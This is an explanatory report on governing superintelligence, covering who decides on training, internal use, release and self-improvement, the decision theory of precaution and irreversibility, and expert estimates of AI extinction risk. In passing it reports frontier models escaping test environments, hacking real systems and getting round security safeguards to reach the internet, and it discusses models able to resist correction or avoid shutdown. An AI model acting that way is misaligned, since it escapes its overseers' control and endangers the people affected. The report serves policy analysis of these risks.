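# Governing superintelligence when a misjudged risk could be catastrophic

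## What has to be decided about superintelligence, and who decides?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. It does not exist yet, and *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats it as a future development. Companies today build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governing superintelligence means deciding whether developers may go on from these models to something far more capable, and under what conditions.

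Some mistakes would be permanent. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that never ends. Developers could lose control of a system that has different aims from theirs and can overpower anyone who tries to correct it. Criminals could use a model that still obeys its users to launch a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives both examples. States could go to war over the lead in AI, or with weapons that AI helped them invent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists drone swarms and bioweapons among the possible weapons. Whoever controls the strongest systems could also seize power over everyone else and keep it.

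Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, would leave less time to prevent any of this. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour, on MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures from early 2025, grows more than 500 times faster than that of people. They argue that once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total will grow at close to AI's pace, and a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. This conclusion depends on those trends continuing and on AI being able to replace human researchers rather than merely assist them.

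### How capable the models are

One common measure of frontier models is the length of task they can complete reliably, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to Fudan University, which reports Anthropic's 2026 figures second-hand, that length has doubled about every four months, from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours for later models; Anthropic's Mythos Preview model also achieved a 52-fold speed-up in a test of code optimisation. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own systems, a figure repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that also reports Amodei's view that no present model can build its successor unaided but that one may soon. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claims that the latest, Gemini 4 Neon of 18 November, ranks first on an index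 of coding agents. Existing tests are running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the models of early 2025 outscored PhD-level experts on science questions where the best models of early 2023 barely beat guessing, so a comparison with experts no longer shows how far ahead a newer model is. METR, a research organisation that measures task length, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone judging the danger of the newest models therefore has evidence of the least they can do but no good estimate of the most.

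### Four decisions and their deciders

A developer makes at least four decisions about a frontier model: whether to train it, use it inside the company, release it, and let it help build its successor. The developer can make each decision separately. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes Anthropic putting off the training of its next model, holding back an internal launch, pausing general releases, and setting a waiting period before new models may work on later ones. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Because they are ahead, what American companies choose and what the US government can stop matter most at present.

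The developer decides whether to train a model. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, from November to January. It wanted better alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and human values) and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model processes information and that a thief could copy. No incident forced the delay, according to the passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In both cases the company's leaders made the choice. Congress has yet to pass any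 of the bills that would create a power to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, according to *United States* (Tam), a lawyer's survey of the rules.

The US government's firmest control over AI training is through hardware, and it is aimed at foreign companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of 19 November. A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows the chips will give companies from China or certain other countries remote access to computing power above a set threshold. The rule also covers remote access used to train models for those companies. The US government can therefore obstruct a Chinese company's training run in a third country's data centre, but an American company training at home needs no comparable licence.

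A model can do damage before any customer uses it, though use inside the company attracts less notice than release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that during the summer of 2026 models from several developers escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Developers decide how their models are used internally, as they do with release. Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It has also let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They can see a good deal and can object. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that this achieves much. He argues that outside testing has become normal at the major laboratories, but that nothing forces the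 companies to act on the results and evaluators have received less access than the companies promised.

The six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have also promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As the statement describes them, neither promise gives the auditor a veto.

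The government intervenes most in decisions about release, where its powers are least clear. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. It also reports that in the same month the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways round their safeguards. Mills writes for a minor outlet, but better-known ones describe the same trend. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) asked whether the review was truly voluntary. That month two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate who gets the newest models, while a White House official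 denied that it approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Companies therefore still decide whether to release a model, but the government can apparently delay the release or limit which customers get it, and it is unclear what would happen if a company refused.

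How a company releases a model matters as much as whether it does. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it later. But Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Neither the company nor a government can then recall every copy.

The remaining decision, whether to let a model help build its successor, is the most closely tied to recursive self-improvement and has the weakest outside check. Anthropic has begun to keep each newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with safety work exempt. This is the company's own experiment, which it can end. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reworked FRONTIER Act in Congress would add disclosure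 and audits for recursive self-improvement. The act is still a bill, however, and an audit is weaker than a veto. State laws such as California's, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, do not fill the gap.

So the companies decide, with incomplete information. OpenAI has said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, but no institution yet exists through which it could do so. To fill that gap, OpenAI's proposal of 30 November relies on an agreement among laboratories, while Anthropic's of the same date relies on the law, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone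 limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

### Two ways to be wrong

Each of the four decisions rests on a judgement of risk, and an ordinary case shows its parts. A driver about to set out on a long trip sees the brake warning light come on. Suppose that in 2 of every 100 such cases the brakes really are failing, and that driving on failing brakes ends in a crash costing $50,000. The probability of the bad outcome is 2% and its severity is $50,000. The expected loss is one multiplied by the other:

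0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

A garage would inspect the brakes for $150. Ignoring the light when the brakes are failing is a missed alarm, which means treating a dangerous step as safe. Paying for the inspection when the brakes are fine is a false alarm, which means treating a safe step as dangerous and so giving up or delaying its benefits. Given these numbers, the driver should pay, even though 98 in 100 inspections will follow false alarms.

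For a frontier model, a missed alarm could mean training or releasing a system that its makers cannot control. A false alarm also does harm. OpenAI described the effect of its September pause as a "real competitive cost", and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Patients who would have benefited from a medicine that AI helped to discover also lose out, though they will not know it. A developer notices its lost lead at once, but most of the other harm from either error falls on other people.

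The driver also has a long record of how other people's brakes have performed, and AI developers have no such record. Amodei objects to treating the danger as a fixed number. He writes that people used to imagine building AI was like rolling dice, but that careful training and a willingness to hold a model back can make the risks very small. If he is right, the probability depends partly on how the developer will behave, and nobody can estimate it without considering that first. thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. thezvi grants that today's safeguards handle most of the problems of today's systems, but he sees no explanation of why Anthropic can build far stronger AI safely, or of how it would find out in time that it could not.

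### What sets superintelligence apart as a policy problem

Governments already regulate dangerous technologies, which raises the question of what is different about superintelligence. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) assumes for the sake of analysis that superintelligence is coming and asks how policy should then shift, without defending any single moral or political theory. Let X be the weight that someone gives today to a goal such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The paper looks for a function f such that this person should give the goal the weight f<sub>Y</sub>(X) in those circumstances. If f raises every X, then people who disagree about equality should all give it more weight than they do now, though they will still give it different weights. The paper calls this map of shifts a vector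 field.

They sort policy goals into four groups: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency concerns the size of the total gain, and under it they name four special circumstances, all of which bear on errors in judging risk.

- Technological opportunity. Superintelligence could raise wealth and health much further and faster than ordinary progress, perhaps even ending death from ageing. That raises the price of a false alarm, above all for people who would not live to see the delayed benefits.
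- AI risk. The authors think it plausible that the chance of AI-induced destruction, including human extinction, is not very small. If so, nobody can set missed alarms aside as a remote worry.
- Failures of global coordination. Developers who race to be first become less willing to accept delays for installing and testing control methods. The race thus pushes every participant towards missed alarms, including those who judge the danger correctly.
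- Turbulence. Fast change can produce ill-conceived rules rushed through in haste, and it can leave good rules behind.

To illustrate how turbulence affects judgement, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 packed into the decade after 1925. They point out that human thought is hard to speed up to match. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

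Bostrom and colleagues draw conflicting goals from their four circumstances. They want progress to be both quick and cautious. They also want "conditional stabilization", meaning that if only drastic measures can avert a catastrophic failure of coordination, somebody takes those measures in time. The measures might include intensive global surveillance or a single world authority. A false alarm at that point would do far more harm than a few months' delay, since it could permanently concentrate power in response to a danger that never existed.

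The circumstances under allocation mostly concern who gains from AI. AI may redistribute wealth and power, nobody yet knows in whose favour, and the gains may be so large that a rich state could end poverty elsewhere with a tiny share of its income. These circumstances affect risk judgement only indirectly, as when a developer hoping for a decisive first-mover advantage is tempted to think its own safeguards are good.

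A risk externality is a risk that a decision imposes on people who have no part in making it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company builds superintelligence, she shares the risk of extinction, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. From this they derive a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks others impose on them, particularly when the harm itself could not be compensated because the victims would be dead. They also caution that innovation brings outsiders benefits as well as dangers, so a rule that charges developers for the dangers but ignores the benefits could give them worse incentives than no rule at all.

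## Why does a wrong judgement cost more as the stakes rise?

The driver with the warning light weighed a $150 inspection against a 2% chance of a $50,000 crash. The same comparison works for any precaution. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would prevent, and p the probability of that loss without it. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the probability above which it pays:

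p > C/L

For the driver, this threshold is 150/50,000, or 0.3%. If the true chance of brake failure were 1% instead of the estimated 2%, the driver would still have been right to pay.

### The threshold falls as the loss grows

If the precaution costs 1, it is worth taking against a loss of 10 when the probability of that loss is above 10%, and against a loss of 1,000 when the probability is above 0.1%. With a loss of 10, misjudging the probability by one percentage point changes the estimated expected loss by 0.1, a tenth of the precaution's cost, and changes the decision only if the probability was close to 10%. With a loss of 1,000, the same mistake changes the estimate by 10, ten times the precaution's cost. At these stakes, someone who puts the probability at zero when it is really 1% skips the precaution, saving 1 but taking on an expected loss of 10.

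A low threshold also means many false alarms. At a probability just above 0.1%, the precaution is needless about 999 times in 1,000, but it is still worth taking every time. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions already allow for this. An emergency room examines many healthy people to miss as few heart attacks as possible. A criminal court instead lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price complains that public debate about AI lacks this habit, and criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. He argues that anyone who sets such a risk aside has to show that it is extremely unlikely, and that the editors had no basis for saying so.

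The rule so far assumes that the precaution removes all of the risk. If it removes only a fraction f, the threshold rises to C/(f × L). For example, a precaution that costs 1 and halves the chance of losing 1,000 is worth taking only if that chance starts above 0.2%. A precaution that does nothing is never worth taking, and a company's pause may come close to doing nothing if a rival carries on.

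Nobody can check whether a new technology's risk is above or below a threshold of 0.1%. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Airlines make enough flights to measure such a rate, and Price puts their record at very roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, but nobody will build 3,000 superintelligences to measure how often they fail.

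Estimates of risk can differ widely even for hardware that engineers know well. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. As Price recounts, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. A run of 25 safe flights could not have shown which figure was right, because it would happen about 78% of the time at the engineers' figure and almost always at the managers'.

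When there are no past failures to count, experts calculate the probability of a disaster instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a million, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the risk is 1 in 100 if this one does. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. A physicist once estimated that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had a less than 10<sup>−40</sup> chance of creating a disastrous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal analysis, objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

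Researchers' estimates for AI are mostly much higher than these, though they vary widely. The disagreement may not matter for a precaution with minor drawbacks. If one expert estimates 2% and another 20%, both are well above a threshold of 0.1%. The disagreement matters a great deal for a precaution with major drawbacks, because its threshold may lie between the two estimates.

### What waiting is worth

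The C/L rule treats the decision as a one-time choice, but the decision-maker can often wait and learn more first. The value of waiting depends on whether the loss is irreversible, meaning that no later decision can repair it. Economists first worked this out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

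The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owners can preserve or clear for farming. Preserving it yields 320 if the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Waiting and then clearing it yields 140 either way. If the owners wait until they know, they can keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't, a choice they lose by clearing it at once.

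The same reasoning applies to a project that might go badly wrong, such as training a much more capable model. Suppose the project gains 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise permanently loses 500, and that delaying it reduces the gain by 5.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait for a test that reveals the danger | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 0 | 85.5 |
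| Wait for a test that reveals nothing | 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 500 | 35.5 |
| Go now, if the owners could stop the loss at 20 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 | 88 |

If the only alternative were never to build, the owners should go ahead, since 40 is more than nothing. But waiting for a test that reveals the danger is worth 85.5, more than twice as much, because they can then cancel the project in the one case in ten where it would have ruined them. The ranking reverses if they could stop the loss at 20. Going now would then be worth 88, slightly more than waiting, and the sensible course would be to start and correct mistakes along the way. Irreversibility therefore favours waiting, but only if the owners learn something from it. A delay that ends in an uninformative test lowers the value from 40 to 35.5.

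Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply put expected values in place of uncertain benefits. That amounts to choosing now the option with the better average. Someone who expects to learn will instead choose later, once they know which option is better. Writing E for an expected value, the gain from learning is

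E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build])

The value of the information can never be negative, because choosing with knowledge is at least as good as choosing without it. In the worked case, building after the delay brings either 95 or −500, and not building brings 0. The expected value is 85.5 with the knowledge and 35.5 without it, so the formula gives 85.5 − 35.5 = 50. Delay lowers the expected value by 4.5, so waiting to learn is better than building now by 45.5.

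Real tests catch only some dangerous projects. Suppose a test catches a fraction q of them and never condemns a safe project. Waiting for the test is then worth 35.5 + 50q, which exceeds the 40 from going ahead immediately if the test catches more than 9% of dangerous projects. Even a poor test justifies the delay when waiting loses so little and a catastrophe would lose so much. But if a test caught every dangerous project and also condemned more than about 53% of safe ones, owners would do better to go ahead without it than to obey it.

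### What has to happen during the wait

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds, which Hanemann (1985) calls independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. The case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment can produce the information, as Charlier supposes in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*. For example, nobody can learn how a genetically modified crop behaves in the wild without releasing it.

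AI involves both learning by waiting and learning by doing. Researchers can understand an existing model better by studying it for months, but some properties of a stronger model may show up only after it is trained. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning for a firm that can scale its technology up but never back down. They propose an adaptive speed limit, under which a regulator caps how far the firm may scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives society the best worst-case result whatever the firm privately learns, provided that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is and that the technology is either simply good or simply bad. The proof doesn't establish where the cap should be or how to enforce it.

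Waiting can give people time to make the technology safer, as well as to find out how dangerous it is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the gain in safety depends on the productivity of safety research. Its scenario uses assumptions based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without protection, the strongest model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the regulator allows. Cutting the danger by that factor means halving it nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a laboratory's computing power on safety research, the work needs at least 17 months. The scenario allows 30 months for development before a rival could catch up. If safety research were half as productive, the work would need 34 months, and the laboratory could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Nobody has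 measured that productivity, so a regulator who orders a delay doesn't know how much it will reduce the danger.

Expecting to learn more later does not always justify more caution now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) considers harms that build up with exposure, such as those from greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and compares two economies that face the same risk, one of which expects better science later. That economy has a reason to postpone sacrifices, because it can then match them to the true size of the danger. But postponing them carries a larger risk into the future, which is a reason to make some sacrifices early. The second reason outweighs the first only if people's prudence, a measure of how strongly they save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. The paper calls this condition restrictive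 but plausible. The complication does not arise in the table's all-or-nothing choice, but it may arise when a company decides how much computing power to add each month.

### When the first failure may be the last

Regulators usually learn from accidents. They can turn experience of familiar dangers into routines, such as the checklists used in cockpits and operating theatres, but Price notes that novel risks don't allow this kind of trial and error. Trial and error works only if somebody survives the error, recognises it and gets another, similar attempt. After an airliner crash, investigators can find the cause and make the next aircraft safer, but after an existential catastrophe there is no next attempt.

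Developers also learn little about the level of risk from a year without catastrophe. By Gan's arithmetic, a 1% monthly risk adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year. Developers would therefore get through the year about 89% of the time, compared with about 99% if the monthly risk were a tenth as large. A developer who does get through it will be tempted to conclude that the worry was overblown, even though that outcome is likely at either level of risk.

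All this would matter less if smaller AI failures came first as warnings. Developers could then start, watch for trouble and stop in time, as in the last row of the table. Koh and Sanguanmoo lean towards this view when they discuss the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. In hindsight, they think the letter was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They are right about the record up to June 2026, when they wrote, but their inference from it is weaker. In the worked case, going ahead immediately turns out well nine times in ten, yet it is still the worse choice when a good test is available.

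Warnings have come since, in that summer's escapes from test environments and in the safeguard failure that led OpenAI to delay training in September. These failures were survivable and clear enough to change what a company did, as the optimistic view predicts.

Suppose that in a fraction w of dangerous cases a warning comes in time, and the owners act on it and stop the loss at 20. Going now is then worth 40 + 48w, which beats waiting for a perfect test only if w is above about 95%. If the test catches half of the dangers, waiting is worth 60.5, and warnings need to work in only 43% of dangerous cases for going now to match it. So the argument depends on whether warnings from real use are better or worse than what developers could learn by holding back, and no one can yet put a number on either for superintelligence.

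One reason to doubt that w is near 95% is that people ignore warnings. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the shuttle's booster seals, predicted a catastrophic seal failure in a memo six months before the *Challenger* disaster. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to go. Thiokol's managers at first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. One NASA official had asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. An AI company in a close race is under similar pressure.

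Warnings can also come too late or be hard to interpret. Koh and Sanguanmoo observe that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, and that new information can change the meaning of earlier signals. If a model's weights are already public, a warning comes too late for a recall. With loss of control, what developers learn from weaker models might not apply to stronger ones. People can correct a misbehaving model that is too weak to resist, but the first model strong enough to resist correction would also be the first real test of whether people can control such a model.

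The incidents of 2026 therefore support a limited version of the optimistic view. They are good evidence that break-ins and escapes can show up while the damage is still small. They are much weaker evidence that the same is true of an engineered pathogen or a seizure of power, where the first event could do large-scale damage.

### Losses while waiting

Delay also harms people. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If a company drills for oil in Alaska five years late, nobody can use that oil during the delay. He thinks that people who stress irreversibility usually mean something narrower. They may mean the value of keeping options open, as Arrow and Fisher did, or losses that differ in kind from others, such as the extinction of a species, though he does not regard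 a species as infinitely valuable.

Delaying superintelligence could cause losses that are irreversible in all these senses. Patients who die before a delayed medicine arrives lose everything, and no later decision can reverse that. The OECD describes a similar dilemma in climate policy, where governments cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions but also cannot undo the warming that happens while they wait.

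Waiting does not remove all the danger either. Gan separates the risk of moving to a stronger model from the risk of using a given model. A pause removes the first risk while it lasts, but existing models still add risk every month, and slower progress means more of those months.

Delay could reduce the gain by much more than the worked case assumes before waiting stopped being the better choice. The limit is about 56 for a perfect test, which is more than half of what the project could bring, and about 28 for a test that catches only half of the dangers. These limits are high because the possible loss is five times the possible gain. Someone who thinks the loss is smaller, or the gain larger, would accept losing a smaller share of the gain to delay.

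A temporary delay still leaves more room for correction than a catastrophe does, especially extinction, which no one can reverse. A government can end a pause when it learns that the danger was slight, although it cannot bring back the people who died in the meantime. This difference disappears if the precaution is permanent, as the world authority that Bostrom and colleagues discuss might be.

So C can also be very large, and different precautions need different thresholds. If the possible loss is 1,000, a short postponement with C = 1 is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 0.1%, while a long ban with C = 200 is worthwhile only above 20%. Someone who estimates the probability at 5% should accept the postponement and reject the ban, even if the ban would work perfectly.

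When economists include human extinction in a growth model, L becomes very large, which can justify a large C. In one calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction risk grows but never rises above 0.000001, and a planner who wants the best for everyone would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it. The share is largest when the planner discounts the future very little and expects AI to bring fast growth. People who care less about the distant future, or expect less from AI, can accept the C/L rule and still refuse to give up that much.

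## How far can estimates of the risk be trusted?

Applying the C/L rule requires a value for p, or at least a fair idea of which side of the threshold p lies on. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, so every published figure is a judgement. The figures range from a small fraction of 1% to 80% and depend heavily on who answers and what exactly the question covers.

### The main estimates

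The most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. As the institute explains in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together specialists in fields such as AI, biological and nuclear risk, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They had months to change each other's minds, but few succeeded. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less.

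*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a later FRI study of 22 people, examined why estimates differ so much. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but FRI expected the answer to close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between the groups. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such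 damage.

Journalists more often quote AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main version of the question sets no date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part and the median answer was 5%. AI Impacts published its newest round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

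*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the details of the new round. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. About one in ten people replied, and they may be more or less worried than those who didn't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader answers critics of the method and argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate it. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

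The Forecasting Research Institute's newest panel estimated the risk under different rates of AI progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10%. The corresponding medians for the years up to 2030 are 0.08% and 1%.

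| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| FRI tournament, 2022: superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| FRI tournament, 2022: AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| FRI disagreement study: sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| FRI disagreement study: concerned | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
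| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| FRI panel, 2026: experts, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| FRI panel, 2026: experts, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

The panel's experts also disagree a good deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. A median measures neither. The 2026 figures are also conditional on how fast AI advances, so deriving a single probability from them requires a forecast of that speed.

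### Wording and selection

The outcomes in the table differ, so averaging the medians would make no sense. A permanent tyranny that left everyone alive would count for AI Impacts but not as one of the mass-death catastrophes in FRI's 2026 question. FRI's panel would count a plague that killed a billion people even if humanity then recovered, whereas AI Impacts would not. People citing such estimates often miss these distinctions. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the AI Impacts median as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports the 2023 median of 5% as a mean.

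Small changes in wording also change the answers, which suggests that researchers aren't deriving them from a worked-out model. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers about catastrophe from future AI advances in general, and the median was 5%. It asked others about catastrophe from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%, even though the first category includes the second and so must be at least as likely. The new round has a similar discrepancy. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2098.

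The rise in the median from 5% to 10% may also reflect a smaller change in opinion than it suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more goes from just under half to just over half. IFLScience quotes the 2023 team as finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered above 10%, depending on the wording. The newest round's figure is close to that, at 51%, though it also includes people who answered exactly 10%.

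Individuals inside the companies often give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two more estimates: about 50%, with no stated date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% within three years, if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The three estimates differ in time frame and conditions, so they are not directly comparable. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to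 International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

How respondents are selected also matters. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are not representative. Of 59 people who answered a survey before a 2026 summit on existential security, half put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25% or more. By contrast, in a study that Portfolio mentions, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about something else.

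In a newspaper poll, 50 Nordic researchers and experts disagreed widely about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university put the risk between 60% and 80%, while others thought it was low and the evidence very weak. Some declined to give a number because too little is known.

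### The case against using such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use numerical estimates of the risk at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that forecasters cannot justify a probability of extinction by AI to a sceptic, because there are no past cases, no tested theory and no record of good forecasts to support it.

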